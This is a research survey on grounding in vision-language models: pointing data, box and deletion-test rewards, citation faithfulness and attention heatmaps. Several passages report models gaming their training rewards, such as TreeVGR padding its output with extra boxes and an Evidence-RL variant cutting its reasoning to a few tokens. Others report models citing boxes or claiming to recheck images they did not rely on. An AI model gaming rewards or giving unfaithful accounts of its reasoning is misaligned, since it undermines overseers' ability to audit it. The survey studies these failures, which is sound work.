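The newer models were trained on far more locations. *Qwen2.5-VL Technical Report* (2025) reports that the model's training data included boxes and points for more than 10,000 kinds of object, along with the pointing data made for Molmo. *Qwen3-VL Technical Report* (2025) describes a similar mix, with extra examples of counting by boxes and by points.

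| Model | Location data in its training | What researchers found in it |
|---|---|---|
| LLaVA-1.5 | Regions from RefCOCO and Visual Genome | Localization heads |
| Qwen2.5-VL | Boxes, points, Molmo's pointing data | Search heads |
| Qwen3-VL | Boxes, points, Molmo's pointing data, counting by pointing | Gaze, binding and relay heads |

So neither the search heads in Qwen2.5-VL nor the object-by-object attention that Haputhanthri and colleagues saw before they fine-tuned the model is evidence that such behavior forms without pointing data. Choosing another recent model probably wouldn't avoid the problem. *Seed1.5-VL Technical Report* (2025) and *Kwai Keye-VL Technical Report* (2025) also list bounding boxes and Molmo's data among their training data, and *LLaVA-OneVision-1.5* (2025) includes a category of training data for grounding and counting.

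None of this shows that location data created the heads. The developers describe training on written locations, which doesn't directly supervise where a model attends. It is fair to call the attention "emergent" because nobody supervised it, but the word is misleading if it implies that the model never learned from location data.

To settle the matter, someone would have to train the same model with and without location data and compare the attention heads. Deitke and colleagues trained a version of Molmo without the pointing task, but they compared only its scores on standard tests, not its attention. The direct and pointing versions in the two fine-tuning studies isolate the effect of additional pointing practice on answers, which is a narrower question. *Thinking with Visual Grounding* (2026) uses a similar design, with versions of one model that reason with boxes, with points or with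 neither. Molmo and Qwen2.5-VL differ in much more than their pointing data, so comparing them can't isolate its effect. The best evidence for emergence comes from small models trained from scratch, like those of Wu and colleagues, because the researchers control everything the model learns from.

### From counting to other questions

Counting is an unusually favourable case because the answer is the length of the list of points. If a model points to an animal and then writes "horse", the coordinates don't contain the answer, which could still come from the source tag.

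Better pointing also seems to have little effect on most other answers. Removing the pointing task from Molmo's training lowered its average over eleven tests, two of them about counting, only from 76.9 to 76.2.

A newer design trains the choice of location itself. In the model that Clark, Yang and colleagues (2026) present in *MolmoPoint*, a special token produces a query vector $q$, and each visual token $i$ has a key $k_i$. If $c$ is the visual token that contains the right point and $M$ is the length of the vectors, the loss is

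$$L_{\text{point}} = -\log \frac{\exp(q \cdot k_c / \sqrt{M})}{\sum_i \exp(q \cdot k_i / \sqrt{M})}$$

The fraction has the same form as an attention weight, so this loss directly rewards the model for selecting the right patch. The sum also includes a "no more points" option, which lets the model stop pointing. Two more tokens then narrow the location to within about five pixels.

Clark and colleagues compared this model with *Molmo2* (2026), which writes coordinates as text and had nearly the same training. The new model scored 89.2 on pointing in photographs, up from 85.2 for Molmo2. Average scores on questions about images and videos changed by at most half a point. The new selection step records exactly how the model chose its point. However, the ordinary attention heads still produce the answer, and the loss doesn't require them to use the selected patch.

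Molmo's developers also trained it to use points as explanations, using 79,000 examples in which points support an answer to a general question. They found this mode less reliable than ordinary pointing and recommend it only when a user asks for it.

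## Training a model to rest its answer on the region it marks

Molmo's training rewards a correct point whether or not the answer depends on it. In 2019, before today's vision-language models existed, Selvaraju and colleagues (HINT) and Wu and Mooney (SCR) published methods that try to train for that dependence. Both methods fine-tune a question-answering model to make its answers more sensitive to the regions that people consider relevant.

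They measure sensitivity with a gradient. The model represents each region $i$ of the picture as a vector $v_i$, and the sensitivity of answer $a$ to that region is

$$S(a, v_i) = \sum_d \frac{\partial P(a)}{\partial v_{i,d}}$$

where $P(a)$ is the answer's probability and $d$ runs over the numbers in the vector. HINT ranks the regions by sensitivity, ranks them again by how much attention people paid to them, and penalises the model when the rankings disagree. SCR penalises it when an unimportant region affects the correct answer more than an important one does, or when the region that most supports the correct answer supports a wrong answer even more.

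Both methods raised accuracy by 8 to 10 points on VQA-CP, a dataset of questions about pictures. Its common answers differ between training and test, so bananas might be mostly yellow in the training pictures and mostly green in the test pictures. A model that guesses from the question alone does badly on the test set, so the gains seemed to show that the models had started to use the right parts of the picture.

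Shrestha, Kafle and Kanan (2020), in *A negative case analysis of visual grounding methods for VQA*, checked this by training with the wrong regions. In one version they inverted the human scores, so that the least relevant regions counted as the most relevant. In two others they gave every region a random score, which they either kept fixed or redrew on each pass through the data.

| Regions that training treated as relevant | HINT, test accuracy | SCR, test accuracy | HINT, training accuracy |
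|---|---|---|---|
| None (original model) | 40.1 | 40.1 | 84.0 |
| Regions people found relevant | 48.2 | 49.1 | 73.9 |
| Regions people found irrelevant | 48.0 | 49.2 | 71.2 |
| Random, fixed | 48.1 | 49.1 | 72.0 |
| Random, changing | 48.1 | 49.2 | 71.9 |

The differences between the four trained versions of each method were not statistically significant. The versions also got largely the same questions right and wrong, with about 90% agreement between the human-guided models and the others.

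Shrestha and colleagues counted a correct answer as properly grounded if the region with the highest sensitivity was among the three that people found most relevant. Only 29.76% of HINT's correct answers and 19.78% of SCR's met this standard. The shares were even lower after training with wrong regions, so the human guidance moved the models' sensitivity towards the right places. But this shift can't explain the accuracy gain, which was just as large when the models were trained with wrong regions.

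The last column of the table suggests that the gain came from regularization, meaning that the extra penalty made the models fit their training data less closely. The models partly lost the associations they had learned between questions and their usual answers, which helped on a test designed to penalize relying on them. On VQAv2, where the common answers are the same in training and testing, HINT with human guidance lowered accuracy from 64.4% to 61.3%.

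To test this account, the researchers removed the regions from the method altogether. They added a penalty that pushes the score of every possible answer towards zero, even when the model is right:

$$L = \text{BCE}(P, A) + \text{BCE}(P, 0)$$

Here $P$ is the list of the model's scores for all answers, $A$ is the list of correct scores, and BCE is binary cross-entropy, a standard measure of prediction error. Applying the penalty to a fixed 1% of the training questions gave a score of 48.9% on VQA-CP, slightly better than HINT's.

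This result shows why a gain in accuracy is poor evidence of better grounding unless the same training with wrong regions fails to produce that gain. It doesn't rule out that training with regions can work, and the models were much weaker than current ones.

### Rewards for drawing the right box

A vision-language model can write down boxes before it answers, so developers can score the boxes directly, usually as part of reinforcement learning. The model writes several responses to the same question, a program gives each one a reward, and training makes the responses with above-average rewards more likely.

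Wang, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Traceable Evidence Enhanced Visual Grounded Reasoning*, used this approach to turn Qwen2.5-VL-7B into a model called TreeVGR. They first fine-tuned it on worked examples with boxes, then applied reinforcement learning to 37,000 questions for which they had the correct boxes. The reward is

$$R = R_{\text{accuracy}} + R_{\text{format}} + R_{\text{IoU}}$$

The first term is 1 for a correct answer and the second is 1 for the required format. The third compares the model's $N$ boxes $\hat{b}_i$ with the $M$ correct boxes $b_k$. It is the average of a recall term and a precision term:

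$$R_{\text{recall}} = \frac{1}{M} \sum_{k=1}^{M} \max_i \text{IoU}(\hat{b}_i, b_k), \qquad R_{\text{precision}} = \frac{1}{N} \sum_{i=1}^{N} \max_k \text{IoU}(\hat{b}_i, b_k)$$

The recall term finds the best match for each correct box. On its own it never penalises an extra box, and another guess might happen to fit better, so the model tended to list every box it could. The precision term stops this by finding the best match for each box the model wrote. Take an invented picture with two correct boxes:

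| Response | Recall | Precision | $R_{\text{IoU}}$ |
|---|---|---|---|
| Two boxes, each with an IoU of 0.6 | 0.60 | 0.60 | 0.60 |
| Two boxes with an IoU of 0.8, plus 18 that match nothing | 0.80 | 0.08 | 0.44 |

The second response wins under recall alone and loses under the combined reward.

TreeVGR scored 91.1% on V\* Bench, which asks about small details in large photographs, compared with 74.3% for the original model. On TreeBench, a set of 405 difficult questions that Wang and colleagues wrote, accuracy rose from 37.0% to 50.4%. These gains combine the effects of the worked examples, the extra practice and the box reward. DeepEyes, a model of the same size whose reinforcement learning scored only its final answers, reached 90.0% on V\* Bench. On TreeBench it reached only 37.5%, well below TreeVGR, but it was also trained on different data.

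*Thinking with Visual Grounding* better isolates the effect of rewarding correct locations. It trained versions of Gemma3-4B that had learned to write either boxes or points in their reasoning, each with and without this reward.

| Test | Boxes, no location reward | Boxes, with reward | Points, no location reward | Points, with reward |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| TallyBench (counting) | 37.2 | 38.8 | 39.0 | 39.3 |
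| CountQA (counting) | 10.7 | 11.2 | 12.3 | 11.7 |
| VSR (spatial) | 66.8 | 68.1 | 65.4 | 64.7 |
| EmbSpatial (spatial) | 57.6 | 59.9 | 60.3 | 60.9 |
| SpatialMQA (spatial) | 37.6 | 38.7 | 39.1 | 39.0 |
| MultihopSpatial (spatial) | 34.9 | 37.7 | 37.0 | 37.0 |

The box reward raised scores on all six tests, by an average of about 1.6 points. The point reward raised scores on two, and its average effect was close to zero. The paper suggests that points give a weaker training signal because moving a point within an object doesn't change the reward, while every small shift of a box changes its IoU. Even with the box reward, boxes did about as well on the spatial tests as points did without a point reward.

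Unlike TreeVGR's, this reward doesn't penalise unmatched boxes, because the researchers' list of relevant objects was incomplete and a model might correctly mark something that wasn't on it. The researchers also capped the number of boxes a response could contain.

In *H-GRPO*, Peh, Roy and colleagues (2026) trained a 3B model to break a question into steps, each with a smaller question, an answer and a box marking a region of the image. To compute the reward, a program pairs these steps with those of a reference solution, in whatever order matches best, and scores the wording and the box overlap. Removing box overlap from the reward raised accuracy on the RoboSpatial test from 70.81% to 72.23%, left it almost unchanged on CV-Bench and lowered it on EmbSpatial from 51.51% to 49.04%. Rewarding the right location therefore doesn't reliably improve accuracy.

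TreeVGR adds the box score to the accuracy score, so a response with good boxes earns some reward even if the answer is wrong. Peh and colleagues multiply them, so the steps earn nothing unless the answer is right. But neither reward requires the answer to depend on the boxes, so a model that relied on the source tag could still get the full reward.

### Citing a box and using it

In *Does the Model Use What It Cites?*, Gajjar and Subramaniakuppusamy (2026) tested for this dependence in small models that answer questions about videos. The models write a chain of steps before answering. Each step contains a smaller question, its answer, a time span, a box and the numbers of any earlier steps it relies on. For example, if the main question is what a baby does as a dog walks away, one step might contain the question "Where is the dog?", the answer "near the door", a time span and a box around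 the dog.

The test has three runs:

1. The model sees 16 frames of the video, writes its chain and answers.
2. It sees the same frames with every box it cited blacked out, and starts again.
3. It sees the frames with boxes of the same sizes blacked out at random positions.

The *cite gap* is the share of correct answers that become wrong in the second run, minus the share that become wrong in the third. It is a deletion test with a matched control, and it needs no video annotations because the regions come from the model's own text.

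The researchers used two sets of videos. CLEVRER shows simple computer-generated objects colliding, and each question comes with a program that computes the answer. The researchers ran these programs step by step to get exact training chains. NExT-QA consists of real videos without such programs, so they had a larger model write the chains and a separate object detector draw the boxes. One model, trained on a mixture of both, gave these results:

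| | CLEVRER | NExT-QA |
|---|---|---|
| Correct answers changed by blacking out the cited boxes | 16.5% | 2.8% |
| Correct answers changed by blacking out random boxes | 7.7% | 2.5% |
| Cite gap | 0.089 | 0.003 |

With the same weights, the model's answers depended on the boxes it cited in CLEVRER videos, but hardly at all in NExT-QA videos. Across five models tested on CLEVRER, blacking out the cited boxes changed 9.7% of correct answers, compared with 4.5% for random boxes. Across five models tested on NExT-QA, the figures were 2.3% and 2.1%.

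The usual check on such chains would not have revealed this difference, because it tests only whether the boxes are on the right objects. On CLEVRER, 78% of the mixed model's boxes had an IoU of at least 0.5 with the object it named. On NExT-QA, the figure was 60% to 62% for the models trained on those videos, compared with 17% to 19% for random boxes. That check was somewhat lenient because it used the same kind of detector that had drawn the training boxes. A person who judged 301 steps found the box on the named object in only 52% of them.

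Bad boxes don't explain the small gap, which stayed between −0.001 and 0.011 even when every cited box matched the detector. The size of the masks doesn't explain it either, because the cited boxes covered more of the NExT-QA videos than of the CLEVRER ones. Many NExT-QA answers don't need the video, but even among the answers that changed when every frame was black, masking the cited boxes changed 4.5% and masking random boxes changed 3.9%.

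A better explanation is that the same evidence appears in many frames. The objects the models named were visible in 14 of the 16 frames on average, while a citation covered two. If a dog appears in 14 frames, blacking it out in the two cited frames leaves it visible in the other 12.

For this reason, Gajjar and Subramaniakuppusamy added an entity-track test, which uses a detector to find every object a chain names in all 16 frames and blacks out those objects along with the cited boxes. This changed 10.2% of correct answers, compared with 5.5% when boxes of the same sizes covered other places. When the model had correctly accepted an option rather than rejected a wrong one, the figures were 18.0% and 7.6%. The answers therefore depended on the named objects, but hardly on the particular pixels the model cited as evidence.

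The chains suggest that the models found the evidence elsewhere. With the cited boxes blacked out, the models cited the same box again in only 14% to 17% of steps and chose another box in the same frame in about 70%.

### What the training asked for

The training data made this result likely. The NExT-QA chains cite only two frames, and the model that wrote them already had the correct answer. Each chain also appears twice, once with the correct option and the answer "yes", and once with a wrong option and the answer "no". The boxes are the same both times, so they don't indicate which answer to give. Of 100 training chains checked, 92 only located and described things, with no step about why something happened.

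The researchers had tried to make the answers depend on the chains. For half of the examples, they corrupted one intermediate answer and penalised the model if it still gave the correct final answer:

$$L = -\log p(c, a^* \mid v, q) - \lambda \log\left(1 - p(a^* \mid v, q, \tilde{c})\right)$$

Here $v$ is the video, $q$ the question, $c$ the correct chain, $\tilde{c}$ the corrupted chain, $a^*$ the correct answer, and $\lambda = 0.2$. This encourages the model to rely on the words in its chain but not on the boxes, because the corruption never changes them. The researchers also tried rewarding accurate boxes, using the matching method from Peh and colleagues, but this had no measurable effect on accuracy or on the boxes.

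CLEVRER differs from NExT-QA in how often the evidence appears, what the citations cover and how the researchers made the chains. The experiment can't fully separate the effects of these differences. Training on CLEVRER with chains written by another model would help separate them, as would training on NExT-QA with chains that follow an object through the whole video.

Even the CLEVRER result doesn't show that learning to cite made the answers depend on the evidence. The researchers blacked out the annotated evidence for models that write no chains, and compared the effect with that of a matched control. The gap between the two effects was 0.063 for the original Qwen2.5-VL-3B and between 0.097 and 0.119 after reinforcement learning that rewarded only the outcome. Models that wrote chains had gaps of 0.062 to 0.094. They had learned to report evidence that this kind of model uses anyway. This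 is still valuable to an auditor, but accuracy was lower: the mixed model was right on 73.9% of CLEVRER items and its counterpart without chains on 90.6%.

A positive cite gap can also come from poor citations. One model trained only on NExT-QA chains had a gap of 0.030 on CLEVRER, though just 15% of its boxes were on the object it named. Most of a CLEVRER scene is empty, so a box on any object matters more than a randomly placed box. When the random box landed on another object, this model's gap fell to 0.007, indistinguishable from zero. The four models trained on CLEVRER chains still had a gap in that comparison.

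### Making dependence the reward

*Evidence-RL* (2026) includes a deletion test in the training reward. For each response, the test checks whether removing the relevant object makes the model's answer less likely, and whether it does so more than removing other regions. The object's location comes from existing MS-COCO labels.

To remove a region $\Omega$, the method replaces its visual tokens with the average of the neighbouring tokens. It then measures how far the log-probability of the model's answer $y$ falls:

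$$s(\Omega) = \log P(y \mid \text{full image}) - \log P(y \mid \text{image without } \Omega)$$

It repeats this for three random regions of the same size that barely overlap the object. If $\mu$ and $\sigma$ are the mean and standard deviation of their three drops, the margin is

$$m = \tanh\left(\frac{s(\Omega_{\text{object}}) - \mu}{\sigma + \epsilon}\right)$$

where $\epsilon$ is a small number that prevents division by zero. The margin runs from −1 to 1 and is positive if the answer depends more on the object than on the other regions. The reward combines it with the score for correctness, $R_{\text{answer}}$:

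$$R = R_{\text{answer}} \, g(m) + 0.1 \, m, \qquad g(m) = \frac{1}{2}\left(1 + \tanh\frac{m}{0.2}\right)$$

Suppose that removing the three random regions lowers the log-probability by 0.2, 0.6 and 1.0. Their mean is 0.6 and their standard deviation 0.4.

| Answer | Drop without the object | Margin $m$ | $g(m)$ | Reward |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Correct | 0.8 | 0.46 | 0.99 | 1.04 |
| Correct | 0.6 | 0.00 | 0.50 | 0.50 |
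| Correct | 0.4 | −0.46 | 0.01 | −0.04 |
| Wrong | 0.8 | 0.46 | 0.99 | 0.05 |

The reward is very sensitive to the margin. In this example, a correct answer that depends slightly less on the object than on other regions earns less than a wrong answer that depends on the object. That is harmful if the labelled object isn't the real evidence. The labels mark where objects are, not which ones matter for a question. In a test of the measure on a model before training, the labelled object mattered more than the random regions for 63.4% of counting questions and 55.0% of questions about whether something was present.

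The measure responds to content, though. Using a random object in place of the labelled one reduced the average margin from 0.268 to 0.015. With a blank picture, the labelled region mattered more than the others in fewer than half of the cases.

The reward's main advantage over rewarding correctness alone is that it can rank responses with the same answer. In one example, two responses both said that a car had four wheels. One assumed two at the front and two at the back, while the other found one at the front, two at the back and a spare. The first earned 0.11 and the second 0.78. A reward for correctness alone would have scored them equally, so the model would have learned nothing from the difference.

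With this reward, Qwen2.5-VL-7B's average score over nine tests rose by 5.94 points, from 61.19 to 67.13. The 3B version gained 4.59 points, Qwen3-VL-8B gained 1.33 and Qwen3.5-9B gained 11.34.

A comparison on Qwen3.5-9B used the same data and amount of training for each reward. The model trained with the margin averaged 73.80, and the model trained only for correctness averaged 61.22, a difference of 12.58 points. But more than a third of this difference comes from one test, MMMU, where training only for correctness lowered the score from 66.21 to 36.00. The difference therefore partly reflects the harm done by training only for correctness. Without MMMU, the average difference is about 9.2 points.

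The comparison also lacked the control that had undermined the case for HINT, in this setting a model rewarded for depending on a random region. Training one would show whether the gain requires the right region or only a reward that varies between responses with the same answer. In one diagnostic, the correctness reward gave every response in a group the same score about 95% of the time, so it provided little training signal.

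Some changes in behaviour fit the intended explanation. FREAK is a set of pictures that contradict common expectations, such as a pair of glasses with one arm. The original Qwen2.5-VL-7B answered that the glasses had two arms, and the trained version answered one. Training raised the model's FREAK score from 12.18 to 26.40. However, SophiaVL-R1 reached 24.18 from the same starting model with training that rewards the quality of written reasoning and doesn't remove any region.

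The trained model also responded differently to missing evidence. Some items in the ScienceQA test come with a blank picture, including a question about whether a cement truck weighs 20 tons, 20 pounds or 20 ounces. The original model chose 20 tons, while the trained one replied that it couldn't tell from the image. The question can be answered without a picture, so an auditor may welcome that reply more than a user would.

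The researchers trained only the model's last four layers, which limits what can have changed inside it. In Qwen3-VL-8B, the heads that find and read a location do so mostly in earlier layers, at least in the task with letters and shapes. If the same holds here, the reward may have taught the model to give more weight to information it had already read from the image and less to prior expectations, though nobody has tested this.

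### Masking results side by side

Two other studies masked the regions that their trained models had marked. Peh and colleagues tested a version of their model called H-GRPO+. *Decompose, Look, and Reason* tested DLR, which has a separate component that attends to the image at each step of its reasoning. The table shows how many percentage points of accuracy the models lost.

| Model and test | Own regions masked | Random regions masked |
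|---|---|---|
| DLR on V\* Bench | 47.3 | 6.1 |
| H-GRPO+ on CV-Bench | 20.3 | No comparison |
| H-GRPO+ on EmbSpatial | 15.2 | No comparison |
| H-GRPO+ on RoboSpatial | 10.9 | No comparison |
| Models trained on CLEVRER chains, on CLEVRER | 4 to 7 | 1 to 2 |
| Models trained on NExT-QA chains, on NExT-QA | At most 0.4 | Similar |

DLR's result is the clearest, because random masks lowered its accuracy so little. H-GRPO+ also lost a lot of accuracy, but it was compared only with its accuracy on intact pictures, so an unknown part of the loss may come from the masks themselves. Its boxes had an average IoU of 0.29 with the reference boxes on CV-Bench. Masking them may have lowered accuracy because they covered a large area, or because the model used something other than the reference objects.

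The rows can't be used to rank the training methods, because the tests differ in how often the evidence appears. A small detail in a large photograph usually appears once, so masking it removes the only evidence. A dog in a video appears in almost every frame, so the model can still see it when some frames are masked. DLR might have shown a much smaller effect if it had been tested on NExT-QA.

It's also unclear whether DLR's training reward produced its dependence on those regions. When the answer is correct, the reward adds a bonus for attending to the same places as another model, SigLIP:

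$$R_{\text{focus}} = \exp\left(-D_{\text{KL}}(A_{\text{SigLIP}} \,\|\, A_{\text{DLR}})\right)$$

$D_{\text{KL}}$ measures how much the two attention maps differ, so the bonus is largest when they are identical. The bonus rewards a plausible map, since SigLIP's attention shows what matches the words of the current step, not what DLR needs for its answer. Removing the bonus lowered accuracy on V\* Bench only from 83.8% to 82.6%. The study reports masking results only for the full model, so it is unclear whether the version without the bonus would have depended on its regions just as much.

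A model can draw more accurate boxes without answering more questions correctly. Of the versions that Peh and colleagues trained, H-GRPO+ drew the most accurate boxes on RoboSpatial, but the version without a box reward answered more questions correctly. Within that test, responses with better boxes were slightly less likely to be correct. On the other two tests, the correlations between better boxes and correct answers were positive but below 0.2.

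### When the test becomes the reward

A measure can lose its value once a model trains on it, as TreeVGR's long lists of boxes show. In another example, *Evidence-RL* tested an alternative version that averaged the margin over every token of the model's reasoning, instead of scoring only the final answer. The model raised this average by leaving out words that didn't depend on the image. Its reasoning on counting questions shrank to 3.6 tokens, compared with 49.3 for the standard version. When asked how many beds were in a picture, it wrote little more than "The beds" and then the number.

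This version earned more reward during training, and its average gain on the nine tests was almost as large, at 10.60 points compared with 11.34. A developer who watched only reward and accuracy would have missed that it left a reviewer almost no reasoning to read.

None of these studies measured whether a deletion test remains trustworthy after a model has trained on it, so what follows is inference. A deletion test should be harder to exploit than a box-overlap score, because a model can draw a good box without using what is inside it. If covering the horse reliably changes the answer in new pictures, the answer depends on the horse, however the model was trained.

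The reward, however, tests whether the model depends on an object by removing it in only one way. A model might learn to recognise averaged tokens and become less confident whenever they replace an object. Its margin would then rise even if it used the object in intact pictures no more than before. Auditors could check for this by removing the object another way, such as by blacking out its pixels or replacing it with another object.

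Training with this reward can also leave shortcuts in place. A model might use both the horse and the source tag, so that removing either one lowers the log-probability of "horse" by 2. Removing each of three random regions lowers it by only 0.1, 0.2 and 0.3. The margin is then almost exactly 1, so the model earns the full reward. Its reliance on the tag shows up only if one of the random regions covers the tag. The reward would discourage using the tag alone, because removing the horse would then have little effect.

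A low score would still be informative after such training, since it would mean the model had failed to learn even what the reward measured. A high score needs support from a test that played no part in the training. The cite gaps and DLR's masking result meet this condition because neither was a reward. The blank pictures in ScienceQA provide a similar check for *Evidence-RL*, though only for whether the model uses the image at all. In the horse example, an auditor could test the model by pasting the tag onto a picture of a car.

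## What attention shows about wrong answers and unused images

*Where Reliability Lives in Vision–Language Models* (Mann, Saravanan and colleagues, 2026) tests a common belief about attention heatmaps on LLaVA-1.5-7B, PaliGemma-3B and Qwen2-VL-7B. People often trust an answer more when the model's attention is concentrated in one spot, and take scattered attention as a sign that the model is guessing.

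They averaged each model's attention over all heads and answer tokens, then rescaled it so that the weights on the patches summed to one. They measured how sharp the resulting map was in two ways. The first was its entropy, which is 0 when all the attention is on one patch and rises as the attention spreads. They calculated it over single patches, whereas Kang and colleagues had used clusters. The second was the number of separate clusters, beyond the first, among the most attended patches.

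Neither measure predicted whether an answer was right. Over 3,090 questions, the correlation with correctness was 0.001 for the number of extra clusters (95% interval −0.034 to 0.036) and −0.012 for entropy. Yet masking the 30% of patches with the most attention lowered accuracy by 8.2 points for LLaVA and 11.3 points for PaliGemma. Those drops are relative to intact images, so part of them may come from masking itself, regardless of which patches are hidden.

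Both results can hold because the correlation compares different answers with each other, while masking compares answers to the same questions with and without the patches. Here is an invented set of 200 questions:

| | Right with intact picture | Right with attended patches masked |
|---|---|---|
| 100 questions with sharp attention | 70 | 60 |
| 100 questions with scattered attention | 70 | 60 |

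The correlation between sharpness and correctness is zero, because 70% of the answers in each row are right. But the models rely on the attended patches in both rows, and masking them lowers accuracy by 10 points.

Attention carried some information about errors. Mann and colleagues trained a neural network to distinguish LLaVA's right answers from its wrong ones, using the model's attention to every patch in every layer. The network reached an AUC of 0.725, the probability that it scores a randomly chosen right answer above a randomly chosen wrong one. A simpler classifier that used only 11 summary features, such as entropy and the number of clusters, was right 52% to 55% of the time, compared with about 50% for guessing.

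The network could use where the attention fell, which entropy and cluster counts ignore. Those measures would rate attention to a single spot on an empty wall as perfectly sharp. The near-zero correlation is therefore evidence against trusting sharp maps, but it doesn't show whether attention to the right object predicts a right answer. Averaging over all heads also lets attention sinks dominate the map. When the researchers used only the most influential heads, attention explained up to 8% of the variation in correctness for PaliGemma and less than 1% for the other two models.

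Other studies disagree about how sharply attention focuses when a model names an object that isn't in the picture. *Beyond the Global Scores* (2026) reports that LLaVA-1.5-7B's attention is compact for objects that are present and scattered for absent ones, and uses the difference to detect false claims. *Same Attention, Different Truths* (2026) reports that attention focuses on specific regions in both cases, and about equally strongly. The studies used different layers and measures, so an auditor would have to test sharpness on the model and task being audited before relying on it.

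### The right region and the wrong answer

Liu, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Seeing but Not Believing*, directly examined where models attend in pictures on which people had boxed the evidence for each answer. In the deeper layers of several models, patches inside the boxes received much more attention than patches outside them, even when the model's answer was wrong. Attention in the four best layers of LLaVA-1.5-7B separated evidence patches from other patches with an average AUC of 0.92.

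They then tested whether highlighting this evidence would help:

1. Use 100 labelled examples to find the 10% of layers whose attention best matches the boxed evidence.
2. Ask the question and average the attention of those layers.
3. Replace isolated patches that are more than ten times as high as all their neighbours, then smooth the map.
4. Darken the picture where the map is low, down to half its brightness, and ask again.

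The share of answers that exactly matched the reference rose by an average of 5.67 percentage points across eight models and four tests that mostly involve reading text in images. Qwen2.5-VL-7B's share rose from 73.4% to 78.4%.

Some of this gain may not come from the highlighting. The second prompt also told the models to use only words from the picture, which can help on tests that require exact wording. Four of the eight models received highlights made from Qwen2.5-VL-7B's attention, so their gains don't show that they attended to the evidence themselves. The other four used their own attention and gained 5.5 points on average. The comparison didn't test highlighting a random region, although a close-up of a random region had provided much of the benefit in *AnswerMap*.

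A model can also attend to the right region without extracting the right information from it. In one example from Mann and colleagues, LLaVA's attention formed three clusters on a picture of three baseball players, but the model answered "Four" with 92% confidence. In another, PaliGemma's attention was tightly concentrated on a dog, but the model wrongly denied that the dog was wearing a collar. Attention on the dog doesn't show whether the model distinguished the collar from the fur.

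Written descriptions can go wrong in the same way. *SPD-Faith Bench* (Lv, Feng and colleagues, 2026) gave models 3,000 pairs of nearly identical pictures, made by recolouring, removing or moving objects, and asked them to describe the differences. In some examples, the model's attention was on the changed object but its text described the wrong change. In others, its attention missed the object. These are illustrations, so they don't show how common either failure is.

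Lv and colleagues counted contradictions by asking a model separately whether two pictures were the same and whether they were different. GPT-4o contradicted itself on 5.0% of the easy pairs and 22.8% of the hard ones. This check needs no heatmap and works on closed models, but it misses errors that a model makes consistently.

### Right answers without the evidence

A model can also answer correctly without using the proper evidence. When Lan and colleagues randomly removed 75% of the visual tokens, the accuracy of LLaVA-1.5-7B and a 4B Qwen3 model fell by only about 3 points on POPE, which tests whether a model can tell if a named object is in an image.

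The models may still have used the picture. With no picture at all, Qwen3-VL-8B's accuracy fell from 97% to 50%, the level expected from guessing. With three quarters of the picture blacked out, it was still 78%. If an object covers 16 tokens, the chance that all of them disappear is then about 1%, and the remaining tokens may be enough to recognise it.

Replacing the object is more revealing because it leaves the rest of the scene in place. When Lan and colleagues swapped in an unrelated object, models still answered "yes" from 27% of the time for Qwen3-VL-4B to 63% for LLaVA-1.5-7B, although the correct answer was always "no". The models' preference for "yes" fell after the replacement but stayed well above its level with no picture. This suggests that the surrounding scene supported the answer, just as a baseball field makes a glove likely even after the glove has been edited out.

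Models can answer some visual questions correctly from general knowledge and patterns in the questions, without using the picture. Asadi and colleagues found that four leading models kept 70% to 80% of their accuracy, on average, when they took six visual tests without the pictures or videos. Lucky guesses on multiple-choice questions account for part of that. The researchers also trained a small text-only model on questions about chest X-rays. On new questions from the same collection, it beat the leading vision models and outscored radiologists by more than 10% on average.

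A model's own text can replace the picture too. Shi, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *Are VLMs Seeing or Just Saying?*, tested this with 800 pairs of similar pictures that have different correct answers:

1. Let the model reason about picture A.
2. Replace A with picture B, keep the reasoning, and add a sentence such as "Wait, let me check the image again."
3. Let the model continue, and check whether its final answer is correct for B.

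In the comparison version, a user asked the model to look again. The table shows the percentage of correct answers for picture B. "Thinking" models have had extra training to reason at length.

| Model | B from the start | B after the swap | B after the swap and a user's request |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-VL-8B Instruct | 69.1 | 46.6 | 58.2 |
| Qwen3-VL-8B Thinking | 76.0 | 36.6 | 67.5 |
| Qwen3-VL-235B Instruct | 81.1 | 61.3 | 77.9 |
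| Qwen3-VL-235B Thinking | 88.8 | 34.1 | 85.4 |

Accuracy fell for all 15 models, and fell further when the researchers kept more of the original reasoning. The added sentence doesn't explain the failure, since the largest model's accuracy was 35.3% even when the researchers swapped the pictures at points where it had written such a sentence itself.

The result shows that an auditor can't treat a sentence about checking the picture as evidence that the model checked it. The original reasoning may well have depended on picture A. It can also be reasonable for a model to rely on what it has already written, because pictures don't normally change halfway through an answer.

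Attention explains part of the failure. In layer 21 of the 8B Thinking model, average attention to the picture rose from 2.5 to 5.0 after the model's own sentence and from 1.8 to 6.5 after the user's request, on the researchers' scale. Doubling the attention weights on all visual tokens raised this model's post-swap accuracy from 36.6% to 54.8%. But in layer 57 of the 235B Thinking model, attention ended at almost the same level in both versions (1.20 and 1.21), although accuracy was 34.1% in one and 85.4% in the other. An auditor couldn't have used the amount of attention in that layer to tell which answers to trust.

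### What normalization hides

An attention heatmap would have a brightest point in all of these cases. A head's weights add up to one over everything it can read, which *PAS* (2025) divides into the opening marker, the image, the instructions and the text already written. To draw a heatmap, software usually keeps only the weights $a_i$ on the image patches and rescales them:

$$h_i = \frac{a_i}{\sum_j a_j}$$

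Take two invented answers about a picture with four patches:

| | Patch 1 | Patch 2 | Patch 3 | Patch 4 | Total on the image |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| First answer | 0.20 | 0.10 | 0.05 | 0.05 | 0.40 |
| Second answer | 0.002 | 0.001 | 0.0005 | 0.0005 | 0.004 |
| Heatmap for either answer | 0.50 | 0.25 | 0.125 | 0.125 | 1 |

The head put a hundred times as much attention on the image for the first answer as for the second, but the two heatmaps are identical, so a heatmap of this kind can't show that the image was unused.

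Reporting the total attention to the image before rescaling would restore the missing number, but that total is a weak test of whether the image mattered. *Same Attention, Different Truths* found similar amounts of attention to the image for real and invented objects, and *When Looking Is Not Enough* (2026) also questions whether low attention to the image is a reliable sign of a false claim. Much of the total may also go to attention sinks. *PAS* instead measures attention to the model's earlier output, which is higher when the model names an object that isn't there.

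Absolute scores from other sources can be more useful. For example, the peak height in *AnswerMap* separated true claims about objects from false ones fairly well.

### Blank and swapped pictures

Asadi and colleagues suggest a more direct test, which is to compare a model's answers with and without the image. They argue that if the answers don't change, the model isn't basing them on the image. That conclusion is slightly too strong, because an unchanged answer shows only that the model didn't need the image, and it may still have used it.

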